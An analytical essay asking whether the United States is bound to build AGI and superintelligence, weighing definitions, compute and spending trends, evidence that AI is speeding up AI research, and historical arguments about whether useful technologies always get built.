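# Is the United States bound to build AGI and superintelligence? Inevitability, infrastructure and the room for policy choice

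## What it means to call AGI inevitable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans, or whole organisations of them, at the same work. Several American companies are trying to build these systems, and many of their executives, as well as many officials and writers, say the United States will get there whatever it decides. If they are right, the only useful policy is preparation, but if they are wrong, building AGI is a decision the country can debate like any other.

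A claim that AGI will arrive is neither true nor false until someone specifies what counts as AGI, by what date it will arrive, in which country and under what laws. People who call AGI inevitable usually leave at least two of these unstated, and their assumptions about them often change from one sentence to the next.

### What would have to arrive

Researchers disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the threshold at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. That is lower than "capable humans at nearly all cognitive work", because a system could meet it and still be worse at accounting than any competent accountant. Under the report's definition of superintelligence, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single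 problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult, using test batteries that psychologists use on people. It scores the systems from 0% to 100%, and only 100% counts as AGI, so a system with superb mathematics but no long-term memory fails. Some other definitions have little to do with cognition. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that tied AGI to an AI system's ability to generate $100 billion in profits.

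Whether existing systems count as AGI depends on the definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, grouped current definitions by what they count as an achievement, then tested each group against the common claim that existing systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many individual tasks. The claim could hold under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on psychometric profiles, levels of capability or the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. Under definitions based on the replacement of workers, it could not be judged without evidence from the labour market. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and relied on sources from 2024 and 2025, so newer models might score differently, but the definitions would still lead to different answers because they measure different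 things.

The forecast date also depends on how AGI is described. In the expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers is 2047, but the same experts did not give even odds to the full automation of labour until 2116. A casual reader would take these two descriptions for the same event, yet their dates are 69 years apart. The answers predate the models of 2026, and the respondents might well give earlier dates now.

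This problem is worse for superintelligence. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, compares the promises to those he has heard for years about fusion power, and objects that nobody knows how to measure a superintelligence. The DeepMind bar partly answers this objection by defining the word, though nobody could run the comparison.

U.S. legislation and descriptions of it also leave these terms unclear. Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), told the Defense Department to set up a committee to study technologies "that could enable artificial general intelligence" and report by 31 January 2027. The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill they introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence to include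 systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would make AGI illegal as well. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the bill's target as AI that surpasses humans in most fields. A ban with the summary's wording would apply earlier than one with The Standard's, possibly by years.

### Eventually, or by a date

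Even if everyone agrees on a definition, the claim that AGI is inevitable also needs a date. *On Inevitability* (Borretti, August 2026) is mostly about what happens when people leave the date out. Borretti points out that almost anything possible will happen over the whole future of humanity, including human extinction. So a person can argue, perhaps correctly, that machines will surpass humans at some point in the next million years, and then wrongly conclude that companies should build superintelligence now.

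He repairs the definition by adding a time limit: an outcome is "n-inevitable" if it is bound to happen within n years. Someone might hold, for example, that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable. He rejects both claims. By his count, two companies in one city do the frontier work, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, with a small pool of researchers who move between the same few employers. Only the United States and China are in the race. He thinks that development this concentrated cannot be a force of nature.

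Counting only two companies undervalues Google, but adding a few more would not hurt the argument. The bigger problem is that the evidence is about a different question from the one he asked. Because the work is concentrated, a government that wanted to stop it would have to deal with only a few companies, but we can infer very little from this about what those companies will achieve in five years if no government intervenes. A reader could accept every fact in that part of the essay and still think AGI by 2031 is close to certain under present policy.

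### Under present policy, or under any policy

Two senses of "inevitable" therefore need separate tests. Let T be a date, and let P stand for probability. AGI is inevitable by default if

P(AGI by T, given present policy) ≈ 1.

It is inevitable under any policy if

min P(AGI by T, given policy π) ≈ 1,

where the minimum runs over every feasible policy π, meaning every policy that the government could adopt and enforce in time. The second test looks for the policy that does most to prevent the outcome and asks whether AGI arrives anyway. Present policy is itself feasible, so an outcome that passes the second test also passes the first. The reverse does not hold. "Given" here means "if the government adopted this policy". It does not mean "on learning that the government had adopted it", since a panicked ban might be a sign that AGI was already close.

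Some invented numbers show how far the two can come apart. Take 95% as near enough to 1.

| Invented probability of AGI | Present US policy | Strictest feasible US policy |
|---|---|---|
| In the United States by 2035 | 95% | 40% |
| Anywhere in the world by 2035 | 97% | 70% |
| In the United States by 2100 | 99% | 85% |
| Anywhere in the world by 2100 | 99% | 98% |

Every row passes the first test, but only the last passes the second. On these numbers, someone with the last row in mind can correctly say that no American law will keep AGI out of the world for good. But an American legislator mostly has to decide about the first row, where policy changes the probability by 55 percentage points. A 40% chance of failure is also large, so anyone who shows that AGI is not inevitable under any policy still has to show that stopping it is feasible and a good idea.

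The disagreement is mostly about which policies count as feasible. A person can make the second test trivially true by treating every alternative to present policy as politically impossible, or trivially false by imagining a government that seizes every chip on Earth. The bill from Sanders and Casar is harder to classify. The House version, as The Standard describes it, would halt the development of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had staff and rules in place. Both versions are in committee. The bill shows that such a policy is conceivable, but not that Congress could pass it or that anyone could enforce it. Feasible policies can also include agreements with China, which would lower the second and fourth rows of the table in a way that no purely domestic law could.

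Forecasts often leave out policy. Genewein and colleagues map the technical routes from AGI to superintelligence but put legal and regulatory constraints outside their scope, so their work cannot support a claim about what will happen regardless of policy, and they do not make one. It is better to state the condition. Zvi, in *AI #195*, a weekly newsletter on AI, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year "if trends continue and we don't slow down", then added that they might not. This is a dated claim about the default, not a claim of inevitability in either sense. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, deliberately makes the stronger claim, arguing that societies end up building any technology that is useful enough.

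A dispute within the industry involved the same distinction. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpoge, an Anthropic employee, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Two days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a post on X. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as writing that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the remaining gaps "are no longer intelligence". In the same post he criticised the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only problem left as lazy. He wanted the whole industry to leave the "default path". ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces his follow-up from the next day, in which he wrote that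 "this path is not inevitable".

Under the two tests, this need not be a contradiction, though it sounds like one. Wang can think superintelligence is very likely if companies carry on as they are and much less likely if they don't. But he gave no probabilities, and it is unclear whether "this path" means superintelligence itself or only the version in which companies pour their compute (the processing capacity that trains and runs models) into recursive self-improvement and people lose control. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

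The second reading fits Wang's employer, Meta, better. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, sets Wang's post beside an August essay in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed to deliver superintelligence "to everyone". Wang also praised Zuckerberg's call for AI companies to devote most of their compute to customers. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* notes that Wang did not say whether Meta is on the default path. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, drew a much stronger conclusion from the same warning and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

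It is slightly uncertain whether the proof that prompted Wang's reaction is valid. Giella reported that nobody had checked it, while The Free Press Journal reported that it had passed several computer checks and that, according to Scientific American, independent mathematicians thought it almost certainly valid. Even a confirmed proof would only be evidence about what models can do, so it would raise the first column of the table without settling how far the second should rise.

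### Why people who see the same evidence disagree

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the dispute over whether AI will transform society rests largely on views of history, so better measurements of AI systems won't bring the two sides together. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, and "skeptics", and they split each camp by confidence. Strong transformationalists believe the change is inevitable, while weak ones believe it is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible.

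Their best example is the disagreement between Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, who used much of the same data. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, accepts that any single technology grows fast and then levels off in an S-shaped curve. But he argues that each new technology starts a steeper curve than the last, so overall progress stays exponential and will lead to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s. Modis, whose early research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks overall progress is in the middle of one big S-curve and will level off.

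Neither method has a good record of predicting where a curve ends. In 2005, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72%; the American figure is now around 92%. Using the other method, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and be recognised there, how long a period forecasters should consider, and whether innovations will overcome bottlenecks. They think science can't prove an answer to any of the three. This is fair for forecasts that run to 2100, but less so for forecasts that run to 2030, where data on spending, chips and the measured abilities of models are informative, even if someone still has to judge how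 long a trend will last. Their study interprets texts, so it shows that such assumptions are present in the arguments of prominent people but doesn't measure how many researchers rely on them.

Believing that AGI is inevitable can also help make it so. Companies and governments that expect AGI regardless of what they do have a strong reason to build it first, and Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, the main cause will be that enough powerful competitors believed it was. In terms of the two tests, the belief makes AGI more likely under present policy and discourages legislators from treating anything else as feasible. Borretti describes a similar effect among people who work on AI safety, where those who put the probability at 100% look for ways to make superintelligence go well and never consider preventing it. The AI Now Institute adds a financial motive, since the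 promise of AGI attracts investment and gives governments an excuse not to act. That motive doesn't make the claim of inevitability false, because a company can profit from a forecast that turns out to be right.

### How earlier choices can narrow later ones

Buildings, contracts and industries change more slowly than beliefs can, and they may do more to raise the lowest probability of AGI that any feasible policy can reach. Economists have three terms for how the past constrains the present.

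Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on the order of earlier events and choices, not only on present conditions. Two countries with the same engineers, chips and money today could end up with different AI industries because one wrote its safety rules before its companies grew large and the other wrote them afterwards.

Lock-in is a state in which those who could leave the established course will not accept the losses from doing so. A government is locked in, even without a physical obstacle, if it has the legal power to halt the training of new models but will not accept the resulting fall in share prices and tax receipts.

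Sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover. If a company pays $10 billion for a data centre and could sell the site and the chips for $4 billion, the other $6 billion is sunk.

People often confuse path dependence, sunk costs and lock-in, which makes the case for inevitability look stronger than it is. History can shape an industry without trapping it, and economists have formal models of when that influence becomes lock-in. A sunk cost is not in itself a reason to continue, because the money is gone under every option. But once a data centre exists, using it costs far less than building it did, so training runs that would never have justified the construction can look cheap. Even true lock-in depends on what losses the people in charge will accept to change course, and an accident, an election or an offer of compensation can change that.

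## Whether continued investment would produce AGI

AGI is inevitable by default only if the present course leads there. People who believe it does are mostly extrapolating, and Genewein and colleagues give a standard version of the calculation. Each year, hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms get the same result from about a third of the computation. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by about eleven a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. Three more years at that rate would bring a thousandfold increase. They think that increase could come by the end of the decade, but also that present methods might reach their limits by then.

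A thousandfold increase in effective compute does not necessarily make models a thousand times more capable. Genewein and colleagues say that capabilities might grow exponentially along with compute, or only linearly. Forecasters therefore need to measure directly what models can do, but models have started to reach the top of the existing scales.

### Where the measurements stop

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Recursive R&D Atlas*, an educational website, gives the horizon as 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours two years later, so it doubled about every three months. METR's older estimate of the doubling time was seven months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the more recent growth at tenfold a year.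 If that continued, models would manage tasks of about three working weeks in 2027 and seven working months in 2028.

The post predicts a slowdown, though. Companies had recently scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so they could increase it very quickly. Once it takes up a sizable share of total compute, it can grow only as fast as that total.

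METR's test may not show whether the slowdown has come, because its longest task takes 30 hours. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* estimates from other scores that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 40 hours.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, partly avoids this problem by combining scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. But the index still needs some tests that the best models fail, and many benchmarks no longer separate those models. Genewein and colleagues instead list achievements such as a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in one batch, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

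These results would have sounded absurd a few years ago, but most are in fields where a computer can check the answer. Much cognitive work, like running a school or deciding which research project deserves five years of funding, can't be checked this way, and neither the time horizon nor the list of proofs measures it well.

### AI systems that do AI research

The trends could also steepen, because models now help to build their successors. Most of the published figures on this come from the AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff have moved from chatbots to agents that write and edit whole files, and that Claude now writes over 80% of the production code the company merges. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in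 productivity.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects other company figures. In Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August.

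The OpenAI figures measure use, and they don't measure how much faster research goes. A company that spends 100 times as much on coding agents clearly expects a benefit, but that doesn't establish the size of the speed-up. Surveys of staff are not much better. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, found that the company's survey was weak evidence about risk because of its sample size and question framing, and because people have difficulty judging their own speed-up.

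METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, provides better evidence. A small team spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Zvi reproduces the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup and thinks AI assistance probably accounts for most of it.

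*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't check much of the rest because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and that competitors could use them to go faster too. METR takes no payment for its work, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. The article adds that METR's own team disagreed on some points.

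Still, this is much stronger evidence than a company's word. METR drew its own conclusions, and the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi.

Anthropic's formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires roughly a doubling of the fastest earlier pace of progress, plausibly caused by AI. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She works at METR but did not see Anthropic's unredacted Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

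METR heard from staff that AI so far mainly assists researchers and contributes little on its own. Its public experiment on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible, fits this account. The volunteers had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models an already optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it further, and The Decoder reports that AI agents had so far made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that picks the apples within its reach, which can save a lot of labour at first without ever getting to the top of the tree.

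### When the feedback sustains itself

AI assistance leads to runaway acceleration only if it speeds up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Suppose new algorithms make training 1% more efficient. The next improvement is usually harder to find, because researchers have already used the easier ideas, but the same budget now trains a more capable model, which speeds up the search. For efficiency to keep growing at the same percentage rate, improvements now have to come 1% faster than before. Growth speeds up if they come more than 1% faster, even with no additional staff or chips, and slows down if they come less than 1% faster.

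Cunningham and colleagues write the condition, in simplified notation, as

a + (b × c) > 1.

Here a is the percentage change in the rate of improvement that follows directly from a 1% rise in efficiency, b is the change that follows from a 1% rise in model capability, and c is the percentage rise in capability that follows from a 1% rise in efficiency. If a = 0.4 and b × c = 0.5, the total is 0.9 and the acceleration dies out. If b × c is 0.7 instead, the total is 1.1 and the acceleration sustains itself. In traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, a is well below 1, so steady progress has needed more and more research effort.

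The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that could design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. He left out the possibility that research problems get harder faster than the automated researchers improve, in which case even fully automated research slows down.

To estimate where AI stands, the economists assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate from Epoch's data that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the ECI. For the feedback to replace the growth in staff and chips, a seven-point gain must by itself triple research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point on the logarithmic scale they use.

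The actual figure seems to be lower. The best Claude score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive by the end of roughly this period, which works out to at most about 9% per point. The economists think the engineers' estimate was too optimistic, and they conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough, though it appeared to be strengthening.

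They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it predates METR's report on Anthropic. Newer self-reports are higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that staff with access to the best internal model put their productivity at 12 times what it would be without AI, double what they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At 15% per point, this doubling would meet the threshold if the newer model were less than about 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5.

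But METR estimates that the company as a whole improves its models about twice as fast, compared with the 12-fold gain staff estimate. The two figures cover different periods, since the newest model has had little time to affect results. Even so, either staff are badly overestimating their gains or most of the time they save is on tasks that don't limit progress, because an engineer who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish.

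Cunningham and colleagues list several such bottlenecks, including compute for experiments, good data and human judgement about what to try. Some gains are also limited. Software that already uses half of a chip's potential can at most double in speed, even if AI improves it. They therefore expect AI to cause spurts of growth, some of which will stall. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would take effect in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as new data came in.

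METR's doubling does not mean that the condition holds, because the economists ask what would happen if staff and chips stopped growing, and at Anthropic both are growing quickly. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes a similar point about research in general: progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work, as long as total work grows fast enough. Companies could also reach AGI without any self-sustaining acceleration if investment keeps growing, which matters more for the claim of inevitability. Two of the economists, in a note for METR (2026), add that they do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

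### The route and the date

Some critics doubt that present methods will lead to AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who for years led Meta's AI research, has long argued that systems trained mainly to predict text will not reach human-level intelligence because they lack a working model of the physical world. The mathematics that AI systems did in 2026 is evidence against the view that such systems can't reason, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim about the physical world. If LeCun is right, companies could still spend their money and chips on a different method, so the failure of the present one would probably delay AGI rather than prevent it.

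Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from adopting them, and argue that adoption can go only as fast as people and institutions can change. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganize the work. On this view, AI could matter as much as the internet and societies could still have time to adapt.

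Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives that gives this some support. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. But slow adoption directly delays AGI only under definitions that require machines to have replaced most workers.

The forecasts below are about different events too.

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
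|---|---|---|
| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence, if the acceleration compounds | Within a year, by "naive extrapolation" |
| Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi | Claude leads Anthropic's research, then nearly all of it is automated | Mid-2027, then plausibly the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI | An AI researcher that can advance the field | Target of March 2028 |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | An AI that could build its successor on its own | 60% by the end of 2028 |
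| Experts and superforecasters, August 2025 | Growth in effective compute triples | 20% and 8% by 2029 |
| Survey of AI experts cited earlier | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median of 2047 |

Several of the early dates are for the automation of AI research, which is one occupation. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in narrow skills such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify the result. A system could then build its own successor and still be poor at management or diplomacy, in which case Clark would be right about 2028 even though AGI had not arrived. The experts who gave 2047 were forecasting something much broader, so differences in definition explain a good part of the gap between the two dates.

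Forecasts of AGI differ partly over how quickly narrow skills will spread to everything else. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, assumes that they will spread quickly, and so has automated research leading to superintelligence in about a year. People who expect AGI decades later mostly think this step is slow. Nobody has measured its speed. Zvi Mowshowitz puts METR's result several months ahead of the scenario's timeline, but METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which is very little evidence about how the skills spread.

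The early dates also assume that nothing disrupts progress. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises a model of recursive self-improvement whose creators explicitly assume no outside disruption, and thinks this makes such forecasts unlikely to come true. That is a fair criticism if the forecasts are meant as predictions. If they are meant to show what happens by default, they can reasonably leave out new laws, but not recessions, wars or lenders deciding to stop lending.

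This evidence makes AGI by 2030 under present policy a serious possibility, and people who dismissed it in 2024 should have changed their minds. But the evidence doesn't support a probability close to the 95% that would make it inevitable by default. Even Anthropic, which has better data than anyone outside it, wrote this year that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

### How long the spending can grow

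Investment contributes the factor of 2.5 in the estimate of effective compute and is the easiest part of the trend to test against a limit. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from about $410 billion in 2025. The table extends that growth rate for three years and compares the resulting spending with present US GDP, a little over $30 trillion.

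| Year | Capital spending of the four firms | Share of present US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $410 billion | 1% |
| 2026 (planned) | $725 billion | 2% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 4% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 7% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 13% |

The actual share in 2029 would be somewhat lower because the economy will grow and some of the money goes abroad, but it would still be very large for four companies.

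The revenue this requires depends on how long the equipment lasts and how much it costs to run. Spending from 2026 to 2029 adds up to $8.3 trillion, or about $1.7 trillion a year if the equipment lasts five years. If running costs take half of revenue, the firms would need about $3.3 trillion of extra revenue a year to break even. To cover the $4 trillion spent in 2029 from that year's income, they would need about $8 trillion, a quarter of the present US economy. Not all of this revenue would have to come from AI, since the four firms also invest in advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services.

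AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to Epoch data cited by Cunningham and colleagues. At that pace, $120 billion in 2026 would become more than $3 trillion in 2029, so the lower target is conceivable. But reaching it would require businesses to adopt AI far faster than the surveyed executives expect. They foresee their firms' productivity rising 1.4% over the next three years. Investors already fund most of AI developers' spending and can cover the gap for a while, but they are relying on a forecast and can change their minds.

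If spending stopped growing, progress would continue more slowly. With the other two factors unchanged, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year, or 90-fold in three years, instead of the thousandfold originally estimated. Progress would probably slow even more than that, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. So the case for AGI by default is strongest for the next few years. If AGI hasn't arrived by about 2029, one of the main trends behind the prediction will probably have ended.

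## Whether useful technologies always get built

A slowdown in spending might only postpone AGI. Many people expect it to arrive anyway, because they believe somebody always builds a sufficiently useful technology, whatever any one company or government decides. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". According to Obsolete, a newsletter whose writer rejects this view, Altman was consciously paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb.

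The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, have written the most complete version of the argument that useful technologies always get built. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, which reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. The essay predicts that AI agents will replace human workers in virtually every job, including physical ones such as cleaning rooms. AGI only has to match people at cognitive work, so if this prediction is right, AGI is coming too. The founders have a financial interest in the conclusion, and the essay ends by inviting readers to apply for engineering jobs.

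### The argument from history

Barnett and colleagues start with how inventions depend on one another. Nobody could build a telescope before people learned to grind lenses, or an electric light before they learned to generate electricity. They call this the "tech tree", a term from strategy games in which players must research one technology before unlocking the next. Nobody designed the real tree, so people have little say in the order in which they discover things.

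Their second premise is that once the prerequisites exist, several inventors usually reach the same invention independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in February 1876. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues see something similar in AI. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

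They also argue that separate civilisations converge. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their ancestors and his had lived apart for more than 10,000 years. Yet both societies had irrigated farms, cities on rectangular grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, much as vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved camera-like eyes.

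In their last premise, Barnett and colleagues address the objection that countries sometimes stop a technology. They argue that bans hold only when people have a good substitute or when the advantage would come slowly. Countries could give up nuclear power because they had coal and gas, and human cloning because it would take decades, perhaps centuries, to make a country more competitive. But nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and America's controls on encryption also failed. Because AI could raise productivity in nearly every activity, they expect any attempt to give it up to fail.

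The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more abstract version in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) and again in 2014. According to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, his hypothesis is that humanity will eventually gain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, if scientific and technological development does not stop.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion, November 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith applies similar reasoning to recursive self-improvement. He argues that if AI can start to improve itself explosively above some threshold of ability, developers will reach that threshold. He thinks sufficiently frightened governments could slow AI down but never halt it completely. He quotes the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that automation gives such a large competitive advantage that a country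 that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

### What simultaneous invention can show

Examples of simultaneous invention include only technologies that somebody invented, so they can't show whether useful technologies always get built. A useful machine that nobody built leaves no patent filings to compare. Historians would need a list of everything that was feasible and useful at a given time, including what nobody built, and they have no such list.

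A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that over some period, the number of teams that independently reach an invention follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent chance events, with an average of m teams per invention. Then

P(no team reaches it) = e^(−m),

and among the inventions that somebody does make, the share that two or more teams make is

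(1 − e^(−m) − m × e^(−m)) / (1 − e^(−m)).

| Average number of teams (m) | Useful inventions that nobody makes | Share of actual inventions with two or more teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% |

With an average of two teams per invention, more than two-thirds of the inventions made would be multiple discoveries, as Merton would expect. Yet about one useful invention in seven would still be missing at the end of the period, and the historical record would not show it. Over a longer period this average rises, so fewer inventions are missing. The model is therefore consistent with the belief that most useful things are invented eventually, but it gives much less support to the belief that they are invented by a particular date.

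The model also assumes that the teams succeed or fail independently, which is no longer true when a law applies to all of them. Héroult's process would have existed even if Hall had died in 1885, but both men would have had to stop if France and the United States had banned the electrolysis of aluminium ore. Multiple discovery is therefore good evidence that no single inventor is essential. It gives an AI company a decent reason to think that its own withdrawal would change little, but it is poor evidence about the effect of a policy that binds every American company at once.

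The tech tree has a similar limitation. Prerequisites determine the earliest date an invention could appear, but not the latest. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas gives several examples of long delays. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) adds the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

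AI may also have been long delayed. Maas suggests that neural networks could have arrived decades earlier if researchers and funders had not committed themselves to symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules. The two-year gap before GPT-4 covers only the last step on the route that developers happened to take.

### Convergence can take thousands of years

The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish provides very little evidence about timing. Writing is one of the clearest examples of convergence, yet people in Mesoamerica seem to have invented it more than two thousand years after the Mesopotamians did. An archaeologist would still count this as the same development in two places, but to a legislator, even a twenty-year difference in when AGI arrives would matter enormously.

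The similarities also depend on which features one picks. The Aztecs had no iron tools, no ocean-going fleet and no wheeled transport. In *No True Scotland*, a later essay, Maas points to Cahokia, a complex and hierarchical society in North America that had no writing system, and to Silbury Hill, a mound that subsistence farmers in Neolithic Britain built on a scale comparable to the pyramids of Giza. He argues that it is circular to define a civilisation as a society with monuments, roads and a standing army, and then find that civilisations converge on those features.

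A determinist could reply that premodern societies are poor evidence about modern technology. Robert Heilbroner, an economic historian whom Maas quotes, thought that capitalism imposes a logic on technical change, which makes the path of American technology in the nineteenth century easier to explain than that of ancient China or Rome. Maas answers that scholars still disagree about what caused the industrial revolution, and so cannot say which earlier societies were on the path to it. This is true, but competitive markets might narrow the AI industry's options now, whatever gave rise to those markets. However, Barnett and colleagues use the Aztecs as evidence, so if premodern evidence doesn't count, they lose much of their own case for convergence.

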